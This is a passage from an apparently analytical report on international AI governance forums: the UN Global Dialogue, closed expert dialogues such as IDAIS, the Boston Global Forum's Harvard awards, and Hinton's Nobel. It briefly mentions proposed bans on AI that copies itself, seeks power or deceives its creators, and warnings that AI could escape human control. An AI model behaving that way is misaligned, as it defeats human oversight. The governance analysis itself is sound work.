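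Like the IGF, the Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. The resolution limits it to discussing cooperation and sharing experience, and excludes military uses of AI. The subjects it may discuss include the safety of AI systems and human oversight of them.

Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported in April that the co-chairs were aiming for "tangible outcomes", and Tammsaar told IT-Online that Geneva should be "AI's San Francisco moment", after the city where countries signed the UN Charter in 1945. The result, which came out in September, was a summary that the co-chairs wrote themselves. It listed four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out, are points that hardly anyone in Geneva would have disputed beforehand: that AI holds great promise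 if countries weigh its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits.

Aneja and Gupta (2026) are more positive in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calling the meeting a rare opportunity while other routes to international cooperation are closing. They work at Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group that also reviewed the Safety Report.

The most careful assessment of the Dialogue is *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk! by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns. They think the Dialogue can help countries compare their rules, argue about them and make them compatible. But they insist that a dialogue needs some shared idea of the problem, or it becomes a series of monologues. So they read the statements governments made in Geneva to find out what the participants had in common.

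The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, but Türkiye, Japan, and the G77 and China did not. The scholars conclude that a rights-based approach divides countries. Leaving the phrase out of one speech is weak evidence for that, since Japan had endorsed human rights language in the Bletchley Declaration. A group's statement can also leave out things its members care about, as Uruguay belongs to the G77 and spoke for the bloc in February's vote. The scholars also found no common ground on basic principles of governance, or on which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace.

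They did find wide support for giving every country access to AI and the ability to set conditions on its use, and they think the Dialogue could produce commitments on this. Access alone does not give a country oversight, and a promise to spread AI more widely would suit the companies that sell it. The ability to set conditions is more interesting, because if poorer countries get money and training to evaluate models, some will be able to check what developers tell them. The panel says most countries cannot do this now.

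The Dialogue doesn't seem to have displaced any regulation so far. According to UN News (2026), Guterres used the panel's report to press governments to act, telling them "do not wait". He also said that "we can no longer say we did not know". The best argument for the UN's approach is probably that officials in small countries without their own AI specialists can now quote an assessment that their government helped to set up. Before the meeting, Ressa called the UN the body that could deal with AI and then asked, "will its Member States move?" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026).

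### New York in 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in 2024, and both countries have a national on the scientific panel.

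The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors. Under the resolution, they are to hold talks among governments and agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The first co-chairs could list points on which people seemed to agree, but governments must accept the wording of an agreed text, and according to the Geneva summary, views still differ on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation, a research group at New York University, suggests that the new co-chairs use the panel's findings to choose subjects for the talks. This could help, as long as governments that dislike a finding don't respond by attacking the panel.

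The understandings will go to a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to create the panel and the Dialogue. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether both bodies continue on their present terms. The panel's first members are appointed until February 2029, so governments could change its remit while those members are still serving.

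## Closed expert dialogues hosted by universities and think tanks

In a closed expert dialogue, a few dozen specialists, often from rival countries, meet in private for two or three days and may publish a joint statement. The participants speak only for themselves, which makes agreement easier to reach but much less binding than in official talks. At next year's UN dialogue in New York, for example, the co-chairs have to find wording that ambassadors can accept on behalf of their governments. Diplomats call the closed meetings Track II and official talks Track I.

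### From the invitation to the statement

The convener, usually a university, think tank or non-profit, chooses the participants and rarely explains its choices. Participants often accept the Chatham House rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. If the convener wants a joint statement, the participants work on the wording together, and those who agree with it sign as individuals. Readers learn who signed, but not who declined or what the group argued about.

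The statement then has to reach people with power. In Venice in September 2024, AI scientists wrote their statement in the first half of a meeting and presented it in the second half to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The policy experts had a finished text to respond to and little say in its recommendations.

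A university or think tank contributes its reputation and gives rivals a reason to meet. A professor in Beijing can accept an invitation from Oxford to discuss research without appearing to negotiate with Britain, and a long-running joint project lets both sides keep talking while their governments are in dispute. The host is never completely neutral, since it chooses the guests and depends on funders, but it can be more neutral than a foreign ministry.

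The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has run a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing for seven years. R. David Edelman, a former official and one of the American participants, defended the practice in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said experts can look for policies that both countries might accept while their governments keep "total deniability". He added that officials don't have time to discuss each problem for a hundred hours, so they rely on outsiders for some of their ideas.

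### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the non-profit FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, which holds conferences at a country house near Oxford. The organisers wanted, among other things, to "inform intergovernmental processes". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* dates the meeting to 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

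Four more dialogues have followed.

| Place | Date | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
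| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | International agreements on AI emergencies, proof from developers that their systems are safe, and money for research on checking such proof |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, and red lines that an international body would help to verify |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Legally binding tests, and delayed release where necessary, for models with dangerous hacking abilities, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

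The requests have become more specific. At Ditchley, Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe should not build them, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Venice signatories described how governments might enforce such a rule, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, and countries could refuse market access to those who did not comply. In London, two years after the Seoul commitments, the scientists asked governments and developers to put safety thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

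The London text, which Tsinghua University published in full, also shows what Chinese and Western experts can agree on. It warns that criminals, terrorists and lone individuals could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and it says that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Its recommendations say little about how the two states might use the same tools against each other. Rivals can agree fairly easily on a threat from a third party outside the talks, but the threat is still real, and Edelman says that officials in both countries worry about it.

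### Who signs

The group of signatories is small. Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four statements, and more than half the signatories of each of the first three also signed the next one. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of the two organisations that have run the series. Signatories from China rose from 4 of 19 at Ditchley to 13 of 24 in Beijing.

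The series is about extreme risks, so experts who think those risks are imaginary have little reason to attend. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed warnings of extinction, is on none of the four lists, while Bengio is on all of them and Hinton on three. The signatories are close to an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Their "consensus" is good evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists agree about the danger, but it is a poor guide to how many other scientists do.

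Some signatories can act on what they sign. In Venice they included the chair of the committee that writes European technical standards for AI, an executive of Singapore's technology regulator and a researcher at Anthropic. They can use the ideas in their jobs without anybody citing the statement, which is probably the most useful result a closed meeting can have and the hardest to prove.

The Chinese developer Zhipu has a less encouraging record. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in September its chief scientist signed the Venice statement, which would require developers to prove to the authorities that their systems are safe. Both signed as individuals, so their signatures did not bind the company. Zhipu itself signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but has still not published the safety framework it promised there.

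The organisers have also arranged for the scientists to present their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and to meet a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, in Venice. IDAIS's published accounts do not describe a similar meeting with American officials, although the US government has more influence over the leading developers than any other government.

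The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, began as a project within FAR.AI and became a separate non-profit in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Packard Foundation's grants page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Partners have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice, which publishes *Noema*, and in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an institute that Yao heads. An organiser who hopes to return to Shanghai has to keep its Chinese hosts willing, which could affect which subjects it proposes, though none of this suggests that a funder dictated the wording.

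### Looking for the statements in official texts

Zhang, one of the four founders, said in 2024 that governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source" for their policies and regulations, but he did not name a policy. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* partly supports him, saying that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "have informed" later official negotiations. But the ITU also thanks Robert Trager for "invaluable" help with its own governance event. Trager had signed the Beijing statement and directs the Oxford initiative that co-hosted the London dialogue. The ITU may have reached its view independently, but it was taking advice from a member of the network whose influence it was describing.

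Several official texts resemble the statements, and the dates help in deciding how much to make of this:

- The Bletchley Declaration spoke of catastrophic harm one day after the Ditchley statement, by which time governments must have largely agreed the wording.
- The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included thresholds that a model must not cross, two months after the Beijing red lines. But the Seoul text drew on company frameworks, and Anthropic had published the first of those before IDAIS existed.
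- In June 2026, two months after the London statement recommended delaying dangerous models, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend one. No public evidence connects the order with London.

China is the best place to look for influence, since its officials heard the proposals in person. Its AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended. That was too soon for Venice to have influenced it, but the Beijing meeting six months earlier could have. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, which opened on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue closed. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) write that these documents address the danger of losing control of AI, among other things.

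The Beijing meeting could well have contributed to that. But the Chinese signatories include Xue Lan, who has advised his government on AI for years, and Zeng Yi, who served on the UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel. They could have made the same points at home without IDAIS. The meeting would have added whatever they learned from Bengio and Russell, or the weight that foreign agreement gave their advice. A draft of the framework from before March 2024 would help settle this, but none is public.

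Statements from these dialogues have had more success as reference documents than as sources for regulators, with nothing comparable to the Brazilian regulator's citation of an IGF group's manual. AGORA, the database of AI laws and policies, lists IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) as "enacted" and marks it as an editors' pick, although the signatories had no power to enact anything. Fortune (2024) reported that three Turing Award winners had joined the call.

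Saad Siddiqui, one of the organisers and a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, is fairly pessimistic about the results so far. He told Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that over the previous year binding regulation of companies had slowed and enthusiasm for safety summits had diminished. He was more hopeful about verification, meaning ways to check that a country or company is keeping its promises. The Venice and Shanghai signatories had both asked for work on that.

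### The Oxford workshop on the summits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, held a workshop on how to organise the AI summits and invited people who had organised the earlier ones. The resulting paper, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. It reports that representatives of past organisers took part and provided valuable context, but it does not name them or report what they said.

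One publicly known source of the paper's inside knowledge is Henry de Zoete, one of its main authors, who was the British prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the government's work on Bletchley, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. Six of the paper's 30 authors have signed an IDAIS statement, and two work for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain from the paper's advice to bring leading AI labs into the core group.

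Velasco and colleagues compared four ways of deciding who attends:

| Model | How it works | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven | The host country invites whom it likes | Quick, and lets the host tailor the agenda | Little continuity, and suspicions of favouritism |
| Curated | Countries qualify by set criteria, such as AI capability or regulation | Focused talks among committed members | A few powerful countries dominate |
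| Blended | A permanent core, plus guests the host chooses | Continuity with some fresh voices | Friction between members and guests |
| Universal | Any country may come | Broad legitimacy | Weak results and an unwieldy agenda |

The paper's two-track proposal, with a core group for advanced AI, mixes the curated and blended models. The suggested core group has 15 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. It includes no African or Latin American country, although Kenya belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. The paper presents a choice between legitimacy and results, and favors results for the core group.

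The paper's other proposals were for:

- core members to bid to host, with the summit rotating between regions and the choice made two years ahead;
- three successive hosts to agree a shared agenda over several years;
- a small secretariat to stay in place from one summit to the next;
- ministers and technical officials to meet between the annual summits;
- the organisers to keep in regular contact with the UN and the safety institutes.

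Later hosts have adopted very little of this. India chose its own agenda and guests for 2026 and opened the summit to the public. Switzerland, the host for 2027, is not in the suggested core group, so it could not have bid under the Oxford rules. After Paris, de Zoete called for a summit every six months, but the gap is growing, from 12 months between Paris and New Delhi to 16 between New Delhi and Geneva. Governments have at least named hosts through 2028, close to the two years' notice that the paper recommended.

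In a July 2026 follow-up, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that the series still had host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and they renewed their call for two tracks. In a way, the workshop had brought in the wrong officials for the purpose. People who had run Bletchley or Seoul knew what worked, but they had no authority over later host governments, and each new host benefits from choosing its own theme freely.

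Oxford researchers had closer ties to the host of one later summit. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* credits them with helping to set that summit's agenda through an "officially designated pre-summit dialogue in India". The official designation was valuable, but safety was a small part of the summit, so any influence Oxford had on the agenda was probably limited to the safety working group.

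### A regular meeting for officials

Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, founded the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence in 2019. Serving officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States take part, along with people from companies, universities and civil society. According to Brookings, the forum had held 29 numbered dialogues by March 2026. Brookings publishes a short summary of each without attributing opinions to anyone.

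The meeting of 23 July 2026 took place under the Chatham House rule. The organisers sent participants a briefing on the topic for discussion, the widening divide between the United States and China over AI. The forum had no Chinese government member. Allies can speak more frankly without a rival present, but they cannot find out from such a meeting what the rival would accept.

The forum makes modest claims about its effects. Brookings reports that Nadine Dorries, then the British minister for digital affairs, called its 2021 report "excellent" and a "helpful step". Praise at a launch event doesn't commit a minister to anything, and Brookings does not say that any of the seven governments adopted one of the report's 15 recommendations. The regular contact between officials may matter more than the reports, but only the officials could confirm that.

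### Candour between rivals

Supporters of closed meetings often cite the Cold War as a precedent, as the Beijing signatories did in their statement. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, and the Pugwash conferences became a regular private channel between the two blocs. At a 1962 conference in London, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in an official offer to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

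AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons in one respect, because governments owned the bombs in 1962 but, as Edelman points out, no state has a monopoly on AI. Persuading officials is therefore not enough, which is a good reason for IDAIS to invite company researchers and meet chief executives.

The argument for secrecy is that people will not admit a weakness, float a concession or contradict their own government if the remark may appear in a newspaper the next day. A Chinese professor who criticised Beijing's policy in public could lose much more than an American who criticised Washington's. Without confidentiality, Chinese participants might only repeat what the official press has already published.

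Nobody seems to have tested whether secrecy makes AI dialogues more candid, but economists have studied a similar question at the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) found that newer members became more cautious in debate but also came better prepared.

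The main argument against closed meetings is that outsiders cannot hold anyone to account for them. The public cannot learn which proposals the group rejected, whether a company employee softened a sentence, or why the organisers left somebody out. The same experts also take part in several of these efforts, which can make their support look independent each time. Zeng Yi, for example, signed three IDAIS statements, co-wrote the Oxford paper and served on the UN's advisory body. He also co-led the 2025 report on Chinese and international AI governance with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who signed the Shanghai statement. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published that report. None of this is improper, but an official who finds similar advice in all four places should not count it as four separate opinions.

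This would matter more if the meetings made decisions, but participants only advise, and governments can ignore them. No minister appears to have cited an IDAIS statement as a reason not to legislate, which would be difficult because the signatories have repeatedly called for laws. The more realistic danger is that officials hear only from experts chosen by a few organisers and foundations.

Some of the objections are easy to address. IDAIS already names its signatories, and it could also list its funders with each statement, explain how it chooses guests and let those who disagree publish a note. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in releasing meeting transcripts would suit a dialogue between rivals well, though Chinese participants might reasonably think five years too short.

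The benefit of these dialogues to official talks is also easy to overstate. Ryan Hass, who ran the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with Edelman, described the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China as "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for several years. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since announced that official talks will resume, and Hass advised the two sides to agree on the agenda beforehand.

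## The Boston Global Forum's awards at Harvard

The Boston Global Forum is a think tank in Massachusetts that convenes meetings, publishes frameworks for governing AI, and gives awards to presidents, ministers and scientists. Its ceremonies take place at Harvard, which seems to provide only the venue, whereas Tsinghua and Oxford help to organise some of the closed dialogues held there.

Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts and the 1988 Democratic presidential candidate, founded the forum in 2012, according to the Boston Global Forum's *About* page. His co-founders were two Harvard professors, Thomas Patterson and John Quelch, and Nguyen Anh Tuan, who had started the Vietnamese online newspaper VietNamNet and is now the forum's chief executive. The Wilson Center's *Nguyen Anh Tuan* profile lists a 2007 fellowship at Harvard's school of government and eight years on an advisory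 board at its business school. The founders therefore had ties to Harvard as individuals.

### What the AI World Society proposes

The forum's main AI programme is the AI World Society, which began at a meeting in Dukakis's home in 2017. *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking and Blockchain* (Weldon, 2025) describes it as an attempt to connect AI development with the debate about regulating it. The programme's best-known text is the Social Contract for the AI Age, a set of standards from 2020. In 2021 the forum set up the Global Alliance for Digital Governance with the Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers.

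A November 2022 manifesto from the Michael Dukakis Institute, the forum's sister organisation, combines these ideas into a plan. Governments would join an AI accord led by the United Nations and apply it at home. Countries that met the standards could use a shared, borderless data infrastructure, and others "will not be connected". The alliance would supervise the standards and make sure data and algorithms were not biased.

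This would be substantive oversight if it existed, because exclusion from a valuable market is a real penalty. The European Union relies on the same threat, and so did the scientists who met in Venice. But the threat works only if the infrastructure is worth joining, and the manifesto's first step was a pilot that would connect companies around Boston and San Francisco. The alliance would also need companies to share their data and algorithms, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

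The programme has since expanded into many areas. Weldon mentions an accord on AI in finance, a blockchain network, an "AIWS Bank" and a board for brands and values, and the forum has also started a film park. Because these projects are so varied, a regulator who wanted to adopt something from the AI World Society would first have to identify which parts were meant for regulators.

### Harvard's rooms

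The forum usually presents its awards at Loeb House, once the home of Harvard's presidents, or at the Harvard Faculty Club. The club manages both buildings and describes them as "open to all" for weddings and conferences. Its *Meetings and Conferences* page lists planning, technology, cuisine and prestige as reasons to book them.

The Harvard Faculty Club's *Policies* are meant to limit how much clients benefit from Harvard's prestige. A client may not suggest that Harvard is presenting or sponsoring an event, or put Harvard's name on the event or on any award. Clients may give the club's address, but all their publicity must state that the event is not affiliated with the university.

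The evidence suggests that the forum was an ordinary client. Its *World Leaders in AIWS Award Updates* lists the forum and the AI World Society as hosts of the ceremony on 1 May 2026. The press release for Macron's award in 2024 lists only the forum's staff and board members as contacts. A Harvard professor may have booked the rooms, but this would not make Harvard the host. Harvard Law School's *General Information* page, which covers that school's own rooms, counts an event as Harvard's only if a Harvard organisation sponsors it and pays from a Harvard account.

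When the Boston Global Forum (2026) announced the May ceremony, it gave the address correctly but left out the disclaimer. That may not break any rule, since the club could have agreed other terms. But other people do get the wrong impression of Harvard's role. When Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, won in 2022, John Cabot University in Rome called the prize the "Harvard AIWS Award" in its headline. Three years later, Venkataramani's *Gurudev Sri Sri Ravi Shankar Receives 2025 World Leader for Peace and Security Award* placed the forum itself "at Harvard University".

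### The winners

The forum has two main awards. The World Leader for Peace and Security Award dates from 2015 and the World Leader in AI World Society Award from 2018. This table gives each winner's position at the time.

| Year | Peace and Security | AI World Society |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Shinzo Abe, prime minister of Japan; Angela Merkel, chancellor of Germany | – |
| 2016 | Ban Ki-moon, UN Secretary-General | – |
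| 2017 | Toomas Hendrik Ilves, former president of Estonia | – |
| 2018 | Sauli Niinistö, president of Finland | José Ángel Gurría, secretary-general of the OECD |
| 2019 | Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, president of the Club de Madrid and former president of Latvia | Vint Cerf, Internet pioneer |
| 2020 | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission | Judea Pearl, computer scientist at UCLA |
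| 2021 | Andreas Norlén, speaker of the Swedish parliament | Stavros Lambrinidis, EU ambassador to the United States |
| 2022 | Volodymyr Zelensky, president of Ukraine, and the Ukrainian people | Amandeep Gill, UN technology envoy |
| 2023 | Mata Amritanandamayi, Indian spiritual leader | Sanae Takaichi, Japan's economic security minister |
| 2024 | Emmanuel Macron, president of France | Alondra Nelson, professor and former acting head of the White House science office |
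| 2025 | Sri Sri Ravi Shankar, founder of the Art of Living Foundation | Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador |

The forum's own lists differ on who won in 2021. The Boston Global Forum's *Celebrating 10 Years of the World Leader for Peace and Security Award* (2025) lists Niinistö as the winner for both 2018 and 2021. But John Cabot University's *JCU Institute of Future and Innovation Studies Joins High-Level Global AI Initiative*, which covers the ceremony, names Norlén as that year's winner, and the Boston Global Forum dates the event to 12 December 2021. The forum's 2024 list also names Norlén, as does a letter to past winners that it issued three weeks after the anniversary page. Norlén clearly won, and the 2021 entry on the anniversary page is probably a copying error.

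The forum also describes Ilves as president of Estonia in 2017, although he had left office the year before. His award was originally called "World Leader in Cybersecurity", so the forum seems to have added him to the peace and security list later.

In 2026 the peace and security award went to "the leaders of the United States and the American people". The forum chose Cerf and Jason Carter, a grandson of President Jimmy Carter, to receive it. At the same conference it honoured 50 "AI Pioneers", including John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 physics Nobel with Geoffrey Hinton. The Boston Global Forum's *AMERICA 250 AI Pioneers* acknowledges that several of the 50 were already its partners or previous winners.

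### How a famous winner helps the prize

Most of these people had far more standing than the organisation honouring them. In *The Economy of Prestige* (2005), a study of awards in literature and the arts, the literary scholar James English explains prizes as a way to exchange one kind of standing for another, as when a rich sponsor gains a reputation for taste or a respected artist gains money. A prize that nobody has heard of gets its prestige from the people who accept it.

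A new prize can build a reputation faster by choosing people whose eminence nobody will dispute than by finding good people before anyone else does. The forum did the former when it began with Abe and Merkel. Every later announcement could then list them as past winners, which made the award look more substantial to the next recipient. The list can also help a winner who is less well known to a particular audience. Venkataramani, for instance, reports that Ravi Shankar "joins past honorees" including Merkel, Ban and Zelensky.

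Winning the award takes little effort. Macron did not travel to Harvard in November 2024 but sent a message to be read aloud. He used the message, which the forum published in *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2024* (2024), to invite the audience to the AI summit he was about to host in Paris. The arrangement seems to have served both sides, giving Macron a friendly audience and the forum a president among its award winners.

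The forum keeps mentioning its award long after giving it. When President Biden appointed Alondra Nelson to the National Science Board, the Boston Global Forum reported the appointment and described her as a recipient of its prize. It did the same for a von der Leyen speech about Slovenia's EU presidency and for a televised address by Macron. Readers of the forum's news are therefore likely to associate the forum with events in which it had no part.

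The Boston Global Forum's oddest award went partly to itself. *The History of AI Award 2021* (2021) lists the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act first, alongside the forum's own framework for AI law, the alliance it had founded with the Club de Madrid, and the book that sets out its programme. The Commission's proposal became binding law for 27 countries.

The winners' gains are harder to see. They already held their offices when the forum honoured them, so the award can't explain those positions. A better test than anything the forum publishes would be whether the Commission, the UN or Nelson's institute cite the prize in the biographies they publish. The Harvard Society of Fellows' *Former Junior Fellow Glen Weyl honored with the 2025 IRF Peace Builder Award* (2025) links to a forum press release, but it concerns a prize from a different organisation. The forum had publicised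 that prize because it counts Weyl as a member of its "family".

The clearest beneficiary was Francesco Lapenta, a guest speaker who runs a small institute at John Cabot University. He spoke at both the 2021 and 2022 events, and his university published an article about each. The first article described his institute as a partner in a global initiative and listed the former prime ministers and officials who had spoken beside him. This fits the general pattern that events raise the standing of mid-ranking people most.

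### Who decides, and by what rules

According to the Boston Global Forum, its directors, "distinguished contributors, and thinkers" nominate and select the winners each year. Its published criteria are "exemplary leadership and contributions" in promoting peace and security, or in promoting AI for a better world. Its awards page has no nomination form, shortlist, names of judges or explanation of what counts as a contribution.

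The eligibility rules are also loose. In 2026 the forum said the peace and security award was for heads of state, heads of government and leaders of international organisations. A parliamentary speaker does not fit that description, and two spiritual leaders fit only if their charities count as international organisations.

Vīķe-Freiberga's award raises a different problem, because she was probably already on the forum's Board of Thinkers when she won in 2019. The Boston Global Forum's *Nguyen Anh Tuan* page lists her as a member, and her biography there dates from when she still led the Club de Madrid. She had guided Latvia into the European Union and NATO and was a respectable choice, but the forum does not say whether its thinkers may vote on awards for one another.

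The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Elisabeth B. Weintz Humanitarian Award* page describes a useful comparison, a prize that this Harvard unit set up in 2015, the same year as the forum's. Its published criteria, such as extraordinary contributions towards relieving suffering, are not much more precise than the forum's. Its winners, who include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Nadia Murad and Médecins Sans Frontières, are just as famous. But the prize also comes with a $10,000 grant to a Harvard researcher whose work matches the winner's, which gives research support that a ceremony alone would not.

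The Boston Global Forum's awards take no entries, unlike the WSIS Prizes, which the International Telecommunication Union has run since 2012 for projects that use information technology for development. Anyone can submit a project for a WSIS Prize in one of a fixed set of categories. Experts draw up a shortlist, the public votes online, and the experts then choose the winners. The vote favours organisations that can mobilise many supporters, but a losing entrant knows the stages and can compare the winning project with its own. Nobody can do that with the forum's awards.

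### The forum's account of its influence

Tuan told Weldon that partnerships with G7 countries, the United Nations and leading thinkers ensure "implementation-oriented solutions" and set the forum apart from academic and advocacy groups. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS* page gives the details:

- The forum presented a seven-layer model for AI and democracy at its own G7-themed event in 2018, and held another such event in 2019.
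- The Club de Madrid backed the Social Contract at a joint meeting in 2020 and urged world leaders to adopt it.
- The Riga Conference, an annual security meeting in Latvia, published two of the forum's papers as policy briefs.
- The forum and UN Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities, launched an initiative for the UN's centenary in 2045.
- The C20, a civil society group that advises the G20, recognised the Social Contract in 2023.

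The Club de Madrid's support has some value because its members have run governments and still know the people who do. The G7 connection is weaker, since the 2019 event took place at Loeb House, while the G7's leaders met that year in Biarritz. The C20 and UN Academic Impact do not make policy for governments. One connection with the UN was also personal. John Cabot University's guest list for the 2022 ceremony lists Ramu Damodaran under UN Academic Impact, and by 2024 he was on the forum's executive board.

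The page ends with praise from von der Leyen, who told the forum's conference in December 2020 that it was "at the forefront of research and debate". The forum had given her its award that year, so her remark was as much a courtesy to her hosts as a judgement.

One would expect the forum to put its best examples on this page, but it names no law, regulator's rule, company policy or treaty that uses any of its frameworks. The frameworks may still have had some effect. Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, and Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, have spoken at the forum's events, and either could have carried an idea back to colleagues without citing it. The forum launched its framework for AI law in December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so that framework cannot have shaped the proposal, though the Social Contract was early enough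 to have done so.

The forum's defenders can fairly say that it does useful work at low cost. It brings together retired leaders, engineers and officials, and some of its awards honour work that anyone can examine, such as Nelson's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. Winners including Macron and Gill have also used the platform to argue for regulation.

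A critic would answer that the award gives politicians credit for governing AI long before anyone has checked whether they have. Von der Leyen received hers four months before the Commission proposed its AI law. Such credit could in principle reduce the pressure to legislate, but it didn't in her case, and the forum is probably too small for a ceremony at Loeb House to make a minister drop a bill.

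In October 2025 the forum promised an annual "Ethical Impact Dossier" on the measurable results of work connected with its awards. The best place to look for such a result is probably the Global Digital Compact. Gill's office supported the UN's negotiations on the Compact, and when he accepted his award in 2022 he invited the audience to contribute ideas. The forum's manifesto, which has the same date as his speech, offered its accord in support of the Compact. Governments adopted the Compact in 2024 without the manifesto's main penalty, disconnection. Comparing the drafts with whatever the forum submitted would show whether any of its smaller proposals were included.

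## Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize and the authority of laureates

A Nobel Prize raises the standing of almost anyone who receives it, whereas the Boston Global Forum gains standing from its winners. On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the physics prize to Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and John Hopfield of Princeton for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Hinton had been warning since 2023 that AI could escape human control, and he meant to use the prize to make people listen. The academy had assessed his research from the 1980s but not his opinions about regulation.

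### The speech at the banquet

The academy chooses from candidates nominated by invited scientists and keeps the nominations secret for 50 years, so outsiders learn little more about its deliberations than about the Boston Global Forum's. But the winning work is published, and other scientists have had decades to test it. In 1982 Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. Hinton, David Ackley and Terry Sejnowski then used ideas from statistical physics to turn it into the Boltzmann machine, which learns to recognise features in data.

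The award surprised Hinton. He told reporters that he had dropped out of physics after a year because he "couldn't do the complicated math", according to the University of Toronto's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*.

Two months later, before he travelled to Stockholm, he predicted that the prize would help when he talked about the risks of AI. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in the University of Toronto's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*. By then strangers were asking him for selfies, a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom, and he was getting many requests for interviews and podcasts. The prize also helped bring him an invitation to a webinar with Nobel Peace Prize winners on whether AI should help decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

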